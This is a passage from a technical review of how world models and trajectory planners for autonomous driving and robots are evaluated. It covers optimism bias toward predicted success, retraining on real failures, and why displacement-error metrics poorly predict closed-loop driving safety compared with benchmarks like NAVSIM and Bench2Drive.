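The recorded path may also have revealed the collision. Each model received four future positions of the car, the first about 0.8 seconds after prediction began. When prediction began half a second before impact, all four positions came after the crash. A model trained on accidents could infer a collision from a sudden stop or a sideways jolt in that path.

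### A loss weighted towards road users

Besides adding accident videos, the researchers changed the training loss. The neutral model is a diffusion model that works on compressed video, divided into a grid of latent values. Ordinary training gives an error at every grid position the same weight. The new loss gives extra weight to positions inside the bounding boxes that mark other road users:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(s)\sum_{t,c,i,j}\big(1 + q_t\,\bar{A}_{t,c,i,j}\big)\big(\hat z_{t,c,i,j}-z_{t,c,i,j}\big)^2\Big]$$

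Here $z$ is the true latent value at frame $t$, channel $c$ and grid position $(i,j)$, and $\hat z$ is the model's estimate. The factor $\lambda(s)$ depends only on how much noise the model has to remove. $q_t$ is 1 if the model has boxes for that frame and 0 otherwise. $\bar{A}$ is large where there are boxes. The researchers calculate it by encoding a picture of the boxes and a blank picture, squaring the difference between the two encodings, and scaling the result so that its squares add up to 1 in each channel. Every position keeps a weight of at least 1, so the background still counts.

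With this scaling, the extra weight is small. The pedestrian in the earlier example is 8 pixels wide and 20 high. Each grid position covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the pedestrian fills 2.5 positions per frame and about 62 over 25 frames. If there are no other boxes and the weight is spread evenly, $\bar{A}$ is $1/\sqrt{62} \approx 0.13$, and an error on the pedestrian counts 13 per cent more than one on the road. If the boxes of other vehicles bring the total to 6,400 positions, a tenth of the video, errors on the pedestrian count only about 1 per cent more.

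To test the weighting, the researchers prescribed a path for another road user and checked how closely the generated video followed it. A model trained with the weighted loss followed the path better than one trained without it, especially for pedestrians. The researchers did not repeat the accident test without the weighted loss, so its contribution to the 86 per cent is unknown. Because the weights are so small, the accident videos probably matter more than the weighting.

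### Choosing between two plans

A planner needs to know which of its options is safer. The researchers tested whether the world model could identify the safer path in 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that scores planned paths from 0 to 1. In each scene, two driving policies proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. The world model generated a video for each path. A detector then located the road users in the video, and the known camera geometry gave their distance from the car. If that distance fell to half a metre or less, the path lost at least half its reward.

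The paths chosen with Vista's videos scored 0.637 on average, and those chosen with the neutral model's scored 0.783. Always picking the better path would score 0.959, and tossing a coin would score between 0.48 and 0.58. That means Vista led to the better path in roughly 58 to 66 per cent of scenes, and the neutral model in 77 to 82 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the accident test, because both paths start from the same image and neither reveals what happened next.

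The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart in six trials. From each trial, they took five images before the dummy began to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. For each image, they used the world model to help choose between driving on and braking, and counted the human driver's action as correct.

| Stage | Correct with Vista | Correct with the neutral model |
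|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| During the crossing | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The neutral model's three errors all came from the last image before the dummy moved, where it led the planner to brake early. Vista's results are close to those of a rule that always drives on. For one image taken during the crossing, the reward was 0.75 for driving on and 0.59 for braking with Vista's videos, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 with the neutral model's.

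The 60 images come from only six crossings at low speed, so they provide much less evidence than 60 independent tests would. The van also never acted on the model's choices. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too long for the van to brake in time.

A model can predict a safety-relevant variable directly, without generating video. The model in *Jev with Foresight* (2026) predicts the time until a collision. In replayed recordings of real traffic, it detected 93 per cent of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 10 per cent of safe ones. A simple rule that assumes every vehicle keeps its current speed detected about as many dangerous actions, but raised false alarms for 17 per cent of safe ones. At a 10 per cent false alarm rate, the rule would have detected 85 per cent of dangerous actions. The learned model did better mainly because it could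 predict how other drivers react, but the difference was modest, so a simple rule is a useful baseline for any such model.

### Optimism bias in robot models

Robot datasets also consist mostly of successes, since people usually record demonstrations to show a robot what to do. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested whether world models trained on such data can predict failure. They define optimism bias as

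$$\mathrm{OB} = \Pr(\text{the model predicts success} \mid \text{the action really fails}),$$

and they report the opposite share, $1 - \mathrm{OB}$, as failure preservation. Applied to the accident scenes, the definition gives Vista an optimism bias of 91 per cent.

To produce failures, they took commands from successful demonstrations and changed them in six ways, such as weakening the grip, opening the hand while carrying an object or tilting the wrist during a grasp. Some of the 12 models they tested took motor commands, and others took a written description of the faulty action. The table shows some results as percentages. "Objects intact" is the share of videos in which objects neither deform nor vanish, and "task completed" is the share that show success when the commands are correct.

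| Model | Objects intact | Task completed | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, small | 90 | 14 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo, small, after further training | 98 | 92 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, large | 92 | 18 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo, large, after further training | 96 | 92 | 12.8 |
| Wan2.1 | 74 | 58 | 87.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 94 | 100 | 35.9 |

The small DreamDojo model kept objects intact in 90 per cent of its videos but completed the task in only 14 per cent. Further training on successful demonstrations raised task completion to 92 per cent but halved failure preservation. A developer who measured only task completion would have seen only the improvement. Kling completed every task under correct instructions but preserved failure in just over a third of cases. Across all 12 models, task completion and failure preservation have a rank correlation of only 0.17, calculated from the published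 figures.

The failure scores are imprecise because they seem to come from only 39 cases. Nearly all are multiples of 1/39, so the small DreamDojo model's decline was probably from 19 cases to 9. To score each case, a vision-language model compared late frames from two predictions, one made with correct commands and one with faulty commands. The faulty-command prediction counted as optimistic if the object was in the same place in both for most of the frames. But the large DreamDojo model completed only 18 per cent of tasks with correct commands, so in many of its "optimistic" cases both predictions must have shown the same failure. For this model, the score mostly measures how little the predictions change when the commands change.

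Yang and colleagues also assume that every altered command will fail. Later researchers replayed similar changes in a simulator, and 1,196 of 1,680 altered command sequences still completed the task. The robot and the strength of the changes differed from those in MiraBench, so this result doesn't give an error rate for the benchmark. But some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as optimism may have been correct.

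### Training on failures that really happened

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used those replays to repair existing models in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered successful demonstrations to different degrees, ran each altered version in a simulator or on a robot, and recorded whether it succeeded. They then trained each model further on both the failures and the versions that still succeeded, without changing its architecture or loss.

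The main tests used Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images together with a value for how well the task will go. A value above 0.5 counted as a prediction of success. On 484 real failures left out of the repair training, a model trained further on the original data predicted success in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 per cent for four repaired models.

In the best of the four, the average value for failing actions fell from 0.60 to 0.30, while the value for successful actions hardly changed. The chance that a randomly chosen successful action got a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one rose from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.74. But the share of successful actions wrongly predicted to fail also rose, from 31 to 38 per cent.

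Xu and colleagues tried the same repair on a video model for a real robot arm that moves a cup. In two evaluations with 15 failing actions each, the number of predictions that looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. Three people rated the first set without knowing which model had made each video. They judged that 8 of the 15 predictions made before the repair showed success, and none of the 15 made after it. The automatic measure had counted six after the repair, so it seems to overcount predictions of success. The repaired model had also trained on more varied data than the model it was compared with, including 24 extra successes, but adding those successes alone did not reduce the number of false predictions of success.

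### Fewer predicted successes can mean a worse model

A model that always predicts failure has no optimism bias and is useless. The repaired model came close to this on LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks. It predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failing actions, but it also predicted failure for 99.4 per cent of successful ones. It had behaved almost the same way before the repair.

Xu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately by labelling every altered demonstration a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model predicted success for 10 per cent of the failures in the training set, compared with 17 per cent for the model trained on correct labels, so someone who measured only this would have chosen the mislabelled model. But its average value for successful actions fell to 0.147, meaning it rated nearly everything as a failure. On new test cases, the gap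 between its values for successful and failing actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the correctly labelled model. It predicted success for 58 per cent of new failures, almost twice the correctly labelled model's rate.

For a vehicle, this kind of pessimism would mean braking for hazards that aren't there.

### Predicting how and when a policy fails

A model can predict the right number of failures but get their causes wrong. *WorldFailBench* compares how the same policies fail in a conventional simulator and in seven world models. It separates planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. On 20 two-armed tasks, the world models' frequencies for these two types differed from the simulator's by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Rerunning the simulator changed the frequencies by only 6.1 points, so chance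 explains only a small part of the error.

The models were worse still at predicting the stage of a task at which each policy fails. Even the world model that best tracked success rates had a correlation of only 0.052 with the simulator on failure stages, compared with 0.903 for repeated simulator runs. When a policy had to arrange blocks by size in the simulator, 66 per cent of its attempts failed while it was grasping the small block and 16 per cent while it was placing a block. DreamDojo predicted 6 and 46 per cent. An engineer who relied on those predictions would have tried to improve the placing rather than the grasping.

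The researchers also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They chose 60 pairs of similar conditions whose success rates in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. Of the 420 changes predicted by seven models, 400 (95 per cent) were smaller than the changes in the simulator. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Two models predicted a fall of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that the policy would do better.

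The 95 per cent figure may overstate how insensitive the models are. The researchers selected pairs of angles between which success changed sharply in the simulator. If the policy also fails suddenly in a world model, but at a slightly different angle, the model would show little change between the two selected angles. Its error would then be in where the policy starts to fail, not in how suddenly it fails. Either error could lead a developer to approve the policy for conditions in which it fails.

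### Missing failures or missing comparisons?

The simplest explanation for optimism bias is that the training data contain too few failures. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) broadly supports this explanation, concluding that its world model's false predictions come from gaps in the data. Hansen and Wang trained the model on 427 hours of recordings from 210 tasks and developed signals that predict where it will go wrong. They then collected new recordings where those signals were high, which let them adapt the model to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 real runs.

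But the number of failures in the training data does not fully explain the results of Xu and colleagues. Their model was originally trained on 2,000 runs, 300 of which failed, and it still predicted success for 80 per cent of failing actions. Showing it the same 300 failures more often reduced this only to 78 per cent.

As in the example of drivers who always brake, a model can ignore the action if the data show only one in each situation. Xu and colleagues show mathematically what changes if the data contain the same situation twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with an action that fails. A model that ignores the action has to give both cases the same probability of success $p$. Its logarithmic loss on the pair is

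$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p) \;\ge\; 2\ln 2 \approx 1.39,$$

with the minimum at $p = 0.5$. A model that gives the successful action a probability of 0.9 and the failing one 0.1 has a loss of only 0.21. Training on such pairs therefore rewards the model for using the action.

An experiment with equal numbers of failures supports this. Two models trained on the same 580 successful replays. One also trained on 140 new failures from the policy's own attempts, and the other on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, which begin with the same moves as a success.

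| Added failures | Failing actions predicted to succeed | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| From the policy's own attempts | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| From altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

Training on the policy's own failures lowered both values almost equally, so the model didn't learn to distinguish the actions. Training on altered demonstrations lowered mainly the value for failing actions. However, the test failures also came from altered demonstrations, which favoured the model trained on them. That model might do less well on failures that a policy produces by itself.

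Retraining also depends on having examples of the right kind of failure. When Xu and colleagues left out all demonstrations with a tilted wrist, the retrained models still predicted success too often for that fault. In one test group, they predicted success for 70 per cent of such failures, up from 58 per cent before retraining. For weak grips, the models improved even without examples. A driving model trained on rear-end collisions might similarly fail to predict a child running out from between parked cars.

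Simulation can supply failures that would be expensive or dangerous to stage. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) finds that when a robot's contact with an object fails, existing models predict the object's movement barely better than assuming it stays still. Training on simulated failures reduced the error in predicted object displacement by 28 per cent, and by 35 per cent for objects not included in that training. It also reduced the error in the predicted difference between two actions' outcomes by 43 per cent. The improvement carried over to real video.

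The evidence for changing the loss is weaker. Xu and colleagues obtained their improvement with the original loss, and the Atari experiments showed that a model trained on unweighted squared error can predict decisive events. Weighting the loss can make predictions of small road users more accurate, but it can't make up for crashes missing from the training data.

### Better failure prediction has not yet made robots better

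Models that predict failure more accurately should help a robot choose better actions, but the gains so far are small. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) describes a world model that predicted success in the block-pushing task Push-T even when the actions were noisy. Adding 8,000 failed runs to its training data reduced this error. The average success rate of policies trained inside the model rose from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

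Xu and colleagues found no clear improvement when they used the repaired model's values to choose among several actions. In a simulated kitchen, one repair made control worse. After 5,000 training steps on failed and successful grasps, the robot opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. After 20,000 steps, the number rose to 26.

Part of the reason is that Cosmos Policy also chooses the robot's actions. When it trains on a failed run, it learns both that the action fails and how to perform it. The researchers therefore removed the action part of the loss for failed runs. At 5,000 steps, the robot closed a cabinet with double doors in all 30 attempts, up from 23, but it still opened the drawer in only 20. The change also halved the model's response to altered actions.

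## Do accuracy metrics predict safe driving?

Many driving systems predict paths instead of images. A forecasting model estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, and a planner outputs a path for the car. Developers usually grade both by how far their paths are from the recorded ones. Across different driving systems, this distance has correlated only weakly with how well the car drives, even though it should be more relevant than pixel error, which also counts clouds and asphalt. Newer scores based on each plan's collisions and progress are much better at predicting results in closed-loop tests, where the planner controls the car, but those results only partly measure safety.

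### Equal errors, unequal danger

Let $y_t$ be the recorded position at step $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ the predicted one. The average and final displacement errors are

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T\rVert .$$

Suppose a car drives just ahead of an autonomous vehicle, one lane to the right, and stays in that lane for five seconds. In one forecast, it drifts left at 0.7 metres per second and ends up in the autonomous vehicle's lane. In another, it drifts right at the same rate, onto the hard shoulder. Both forecasts have an average displacement error (ADE) of (0.7 + 1.4 + 2.1 + 2.8 + 3.5) / 5 = 2.1 metres and a final displacement error (FDE) of 3.5 metres, but only the first makes the autonomous vehicle brake unnecessarily.

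Now suppose the car does move into the vehicle's lane. A forecast that keeps the car in its own lane again has errors of 2.1 and 3.5 metres. A forecast that gets the lane change right but places the car up to 3.5 metres too far ahead has the same errors, but only this forecast lets the planner anticipate the lane change. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) gives a similar example from a simulated head-on encounter, where two forecasts have identical ADE and FDE but only one veers into the vehicle's path.

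Forecasting models often output several possible paths, each with a probability. The usual score, minADE, measures the error of only the path closest to the recorded one. If a car changes lanes and one of a model's six paths matches that lane change, the model gets full credit, even if it gave that path a probability of 0.1 per cent and the planner ignored it.

Weighting each path's error by its predicted probability creates a different problem. Suppose the car changes lane with a probability of 10 per cent, and the two possible paths are on average $d$ metres apart. If the model gives the lane change a probability of $q$, its expected weighted error is

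$$0.1\,(1-q)\,d + 0.9\,q\,d = (0.1 + 0.8q)\,d .$$

The error is lowest, at $0.10d$, when the model never predicts the lane change ($q = 0$). A model that gives the lane change its true probability of 10 per cent has an error of $0.18d$.

### Warnings from 2018 to 2023

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared each network's steering error on recordings with its success rate when it drove. When the recordings came from an expert driver and a single forward camera, the correlation between squared error and success was only 0.39 in magnitude.

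Better test data raised the correlation to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they included side cameras, whose view is roughly that from a car that has veered off course. With the original recordings, the correlation was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for a measure that checked only whether the network steered left, right or straight. Giving more weight to errors at high speed did not improve the correlation. All these figures leave out the half of the results with the worst recorded error, which probably makes the correlations weaker than they would be over the full range.

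Two of the networks had similar errors, but one completed most trials while the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, the network that crashed made a large steering error in a turn, but the error was so brief that it barely raised the average.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores could move in opposite directions. The paper used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan's open-loop score measures displacement and heading errors over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits and comfort. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

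| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human driver | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM is a rule more than twenty years old that follows the lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. PDM-Open is a small network whose only inputs are the centre line of the route and the car's own motion, so it has no information about other vehicles. It imitates the human path better than IDM does, but when it drives, its errors accumulate and can take the car off the road. PDM-Closed simulates 15 variants of the IDM rule and picks the best.

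A planner's open-loop score can rise without any change in how the car drives. PDM-Hybrid takes the path from PDM-Closed and uses a network to change only the part more than two seconds ahead. The controller in nuPlan uses only the first two seconds, so the open-loop score doubled while the car drove exactly as before.

The benchmark's paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), reports the same pattern but warns that the reacting traffic also follows a version of IDM, which may favour the IDM planner. That can't be the main reason the planner leads, because it scored almost the same against recorded traffic.

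A planner can score well on the nuScenes city recordings without using any images of the road. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a network called Ego-MLP on only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command. Its average displacement error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, two well-known camera-based systems, when they also received data on the car's own motion. All three systems' plans hit recorded obstacles at similar rates, between 0.33 and 0.37 per cent.

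In 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data the car drives straight on, so continuing the current motion is usually close to the right answer. VAD also appeared to rely on this, because when the researchers blanked all its camera images, its plans became only slightly less accurate even though it could no longer detect objects. Measuring how often plans crossed the edge of the road did separate the systems. Ego-MLP's plans did so in 2.9 per cent of cases, compared with 1.6 per cent for UniAD and 2.5 per cent for VAD.

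### Checking the plan instead of its distance

The NAVSIM benchmark, introduced in 2024, responds to these problems by grading what a plan would lead to. It gives the planner one moment from a real recording and simulates the car following the resulting plan for four seconds. The other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does, so this is still open-loop evaluation. The benchmark then calculates the PDM Score:

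$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C} + 5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12} .$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a large enough time margin before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. The car can take a different path from the human driver without losing points, as long as it drives safely and makes progress.

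A plan that is safe and comfortable and achieves 80 per cent of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12 = 0.92. If the car causes a collision, it normally scores 0. A car that doesn't move can still score 7 / 12 = 0.58 if standing still is safe.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well open-loop scores predict results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Each route contains a difficult situation, and the other vehicles react to the car. The researchers collected published results for systems that had been through both kinds of test and ran no new trials.

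Across seven systems, the reported rank correlation between displacement error and driving score is −0.36. Lower error is better, so a perfect metric would have a correlation of −1. The correlation calculated from the published figures is even weaker, at about −0.14.

A longer list in *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result. Across its 11 systems and variants, the rank correlation between displacement error and driving score is −0.26, but it is about zero without AD-MLP. That network, which like Ego-MLP takes no images as input, had by far the largest displacement error, 3.64 metres, and the lowest driving score, 18. Displacement error can therefore identify a system that drives very badly if the recordings contain enough difficult driving, but here it could not rank the others.

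The PDM Score did far better. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90. Wang and colleagues also examined its terms separately:

| Measure | Range over the eight systems | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 97.8–99.5 | 0.45 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 92.9–97.2 | 0.59 |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 91.9–99.0 | 0.71 |
| Progress (EP) | 78.7–91.3 | 0.83 |
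| PDM Score | 83.4–93.5 | 0.90 |

Comfort is omitted because every system scored at least 99.9. Collision scores are also near the maximum, with seven of the eight systems between 97.8 and 98.6. With about 12,000 scenes in NAVSIM's test set, a score near 98.4 has a standard error of roughly 0.1 points, so several of these systems are too close to rank reliably.

Collisions remain a problem even when scores fall in a narrow range near 100. A score of 98.5 corresponds to an at-fault collision in about one of every 67 four-second plans, or one for every four and a half minutes of driving. Human drivers cause collisions far less often than that, although the rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, because NAVSIM selects difficult moments and its traffic never yields.

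### Why did SafeDrive fall behind?

The two benchmarks' results differ most clearly for a system called SafeDrive. On one, it had the best scores for collision avoidance, staying on the road and time to collision, and the third-highest PDM Score, 91.6. On the other, Bench2Drive, it came only fifth, with a driving score of 66.8.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. A slightly slow car loses little in four seconds, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and run out of time. CARLA's standard rules also multiply the driving score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly, whereas NAVSIM has no such penalty.

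The published figures don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive's progress score of 84.3 was the third highest of the eight. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt had lower NAVSIM progress scores, 82.3 and 81.8, but their driving scores were 76.2 and 73.9. The comparison also used Bench2Drive's own rules, which report speed separately and leave the penalty out of the driving score.

Slow driving can still lower the driving score indirectly, because cars that stall or crawl leave routes unfinished. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran eight systems on Bench2Drive and found a correlation of 0.85 between driving score and speed relative to nearby traffic. But caution may not explain SafeDrive's low score. The system in *iPad* had a similar PDM Score (91.7), made more progress (88.0) and got an even lower driving score (65.0). With so few systems, adding it to the eight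 noticeably reduces the rank correlation with driving score, from 0.90 to 0.83 for the PDM Score and from 0.83 to 0.77 for progress.

### A high driving score can include a collision

Even a perfect prediction of the driving score would not be a prediction of safety. On Bench2Drive, the score for $n$ routes is

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{RC}_i \prod_j p_j^{(i)} ,$$

where $\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each $p_j^{(i)}$ is a penalty for one violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the route's score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7.

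A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, while one that stops safely after 40 per cent of the route and stays there scores 40. This ranking is wrong for safety, though it makes some sense for a contest between driving systems, in which a car that never arrives is useless.

This may help explain why progress predicts the driving score so much better than collision avoidance does. Wang and colleagues also tried simpler formulas, and multiplying only the road and progress terms, which leaves out collisions, gave the same rank correlation with the driving score as the full PDM Score, 0.90. The result partly reflects the narrow range of the collision term, but a developer who chose a metric by this correlation alone would have no reason to count collisions.

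A system's driving score can also reflect steering that the system didn't plan. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often overrides a system's planned steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at 5 metres a second scored 48.6 with the default controller. Correcting UniAD's score would not change the ranking in the cross-benchmark study, because UniAD already had the lowest driving score there. However, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not test most of the other systems in that study.

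Bench2Drive's separate comfort score had a worse fault. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still, so the cars that got stuck most often were rated the most comfortable.

### The same forecasts with different planners

Some driving systems keep forecasting and planning separate, so researchers can change one and hold the other fixed. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) did this in 50 nuPlan scenes where the car had to respond to another road user, such as a merging vehicle or a crossing pedestrian. They paired each forecasting model with both a single-path planner, which uses only the most likely path of each road user, and a branching planner, which prepares different responses to several possible paths.

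| Forecasting model | minADE during the runs | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, branching planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% |
| Simple motion rules | 1.52–2.93 m | 18% | 4% |

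With the single-path planner, the car collided in 12 per cent of scenes even when it was given everyone's exact future movements, so better forecasts could not have prevented those collisions. Switching to the branching planner reduced collisions for every forecasting model, by more than most of the differences in collision rate between the models.

MTR-Mini has 86 per cent fewer parameters than MTR. With the branching planner, it had three fewer collisions and a better overall score, 0.850 against 0.818 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the single-path planner, it had two more collisions and the same overall score. Each scene is 2 per cent of the test, so these differences are too small to show that either model is safer, and they provide no evidence that the larger one drives better.

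Accuracy did matter when errors were large. With the branching planner, the simple motion rules had the lowest overall score, 0.748, and results worsened only when the average error during a run exceeded about 1.3 metres. Stability also seemed to matter. The two Autobot models' forecasts changed most from one moment to the next, and both models had low overall scores with the single-path planner, probably because the planner had to keep revising its plan. ADE and FDE don't measure this instability because they score each forecast separately.

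### When better forecasts do go with fewer failures

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the self-driving taxi company Waymo, found a much closer relationship. The researchers trained 84 models with the same basic design, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving. The training loss and the displacement errors fell as computing power, model size and data increased together.

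They then gave models from this series a short extra training to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, and some reacted. The number of failed runs $\eta$ also fell as the training computation $C$ increased, roughly following a power law:

$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{b} + K .$$

Here $b$ is negative, and $K$ is the number of failures that would remain no matter how much computation the developers added. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the result reflects human-like driving as well as safety. The report gives no separate curve for collisions. The computing budgets span little more than a factor of 100, and the researchers caution that establishing a power law for displacement error would require a far wider range.

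This doesn't contradict the comparisons between different systems. Suppose failures depend on both forecast error and a system's design, such as how it chooses among possible plans:

| Model | Average error | Failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Design A, small | 1.0 m | 20 |
| Design A, medium | 0.8 m | 16 |
| Design A, large | 0.6 m | 12 |
| Design B, small | 0.9 m | 30 |
| Design B, medium | 0.7 m | 26 |
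| Design B, large | 0.5 m | 22 |

Among models of the same design, those with lower displacement error always fail less often. Across all six models, however, the rank correlation between error and failure rate is only 0.2, and the model with the lowest error fails almost twice as often as the model that fails least. Displacement error would be a good guide for a company enlarging one model, but a poor guide for choosing between two companies' models.

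Baniodeh and colleagues explain the earlier findings in much the same way, noting that those studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective. To remove one such difference, they adjusted each of their models to drive about as assertively as the others. Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study as evidence that the relationship does not hold across designs, but that study tested only one design.

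The MTR and Wayformer results are only a weak counterexample. The larger and smaller versions of each model shared a design, but the larger ones were hardly more accurate on nuPlan. Across all its recordings, MTR and MTR-Mini both had a minADE of 0.64 metres, and both versions of Wayformer had 0.57. During the test runs, the larger MTR was more accurate by 4 centimetres and the larger Wayformer by 1 centimetre. In 50 scenes, chance could easily hide any effect of such small differences on driving.

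Open-loop tests that measure understanding rather than distance correlate moderately with closed-loop driving results. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested general vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on driving tasks. The models' closed-loop results had a rank correlation of 0.66 with their scores for recognising what is in a scene, 0.60 with those for combining it into an overall picture and 0.42 with those for higher-level reasoning.

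### Leading models still fail simple turns

Two surveys from the summer of 2026 treat open-loop results as supporting evidence. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes them as auxiliary indicators, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends reporting at least one test on real recordings and one with traffic that reacts.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) shows how large the gap between planning and driving can still be. On NAVSIM, the plans of four leading systems succeeded in 86 to 95 per cent of turns under a strict rule. The same systems also had to drive 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets as photorealistic scenes. They passed far fewer of these, even though the rule was more lenient.

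| System | NAVSIM score (version 2) | Turns passed in AlpaSim | Turns passed in Odyssey | Turns passed in HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human driver | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The system with the lowest NAVSIM score, garage, passed the most turns in two of the three simulators. It had an advantage in AlpaSim because its developers had used that simulator. None of the systems came from Odyssey, and the results there for garage, DrivoR and WA-JEPA are too close to rank.

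In most failures, the car left the road or hit something beside it. Only about a tenth were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. The cause was often a small heading error that the system failed to correct. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, three systems failed between 18 and 32 per cent of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

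Rotating each plan slightly to cancel the car's heading error rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued only 3. NAVSIM can't detect this weakness well, because its plans start on or near the human driver's path and the system never has to recover from its own errors.

Averaging closed-loop scores over whole routes also hides failures. In HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 overall, but WA-JEPA passes 68 per cent of the turns and garage 51 per cent. The overall score depends mostly on how a car reacts to vehicles inserted into the scene, some of which steer to hit it.

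Tests built around a specific danger give more direct evidence about safety. Gao and colleagues cite one based on the crash scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, in which the car meets a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. UniAD collided in 89 per cent of runs and VAD in 93 per cent, although both had collision rates below 0.4 per cent in the open-loop test on nuScenes.

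## Should perception errors be judged by their effect on the planner?

A planner can only avoid a pedestrian that the car's perception system has reported. The core of that system is usually an object detector, a network that uses camera images or laser scans to place a three-dimensional box around each road user. Standard detector scores give all mistakes of the same kind equal weight, whereas planner-based scores weight each mistake by how much it changes the car's plan. Planner-based scores are better at identifying dangerous mistakes in individual scenes. But when researchers tested 16 detectors in a driving simulator, the standard scores mostly predicted the driving results better.

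### What the standard scores count

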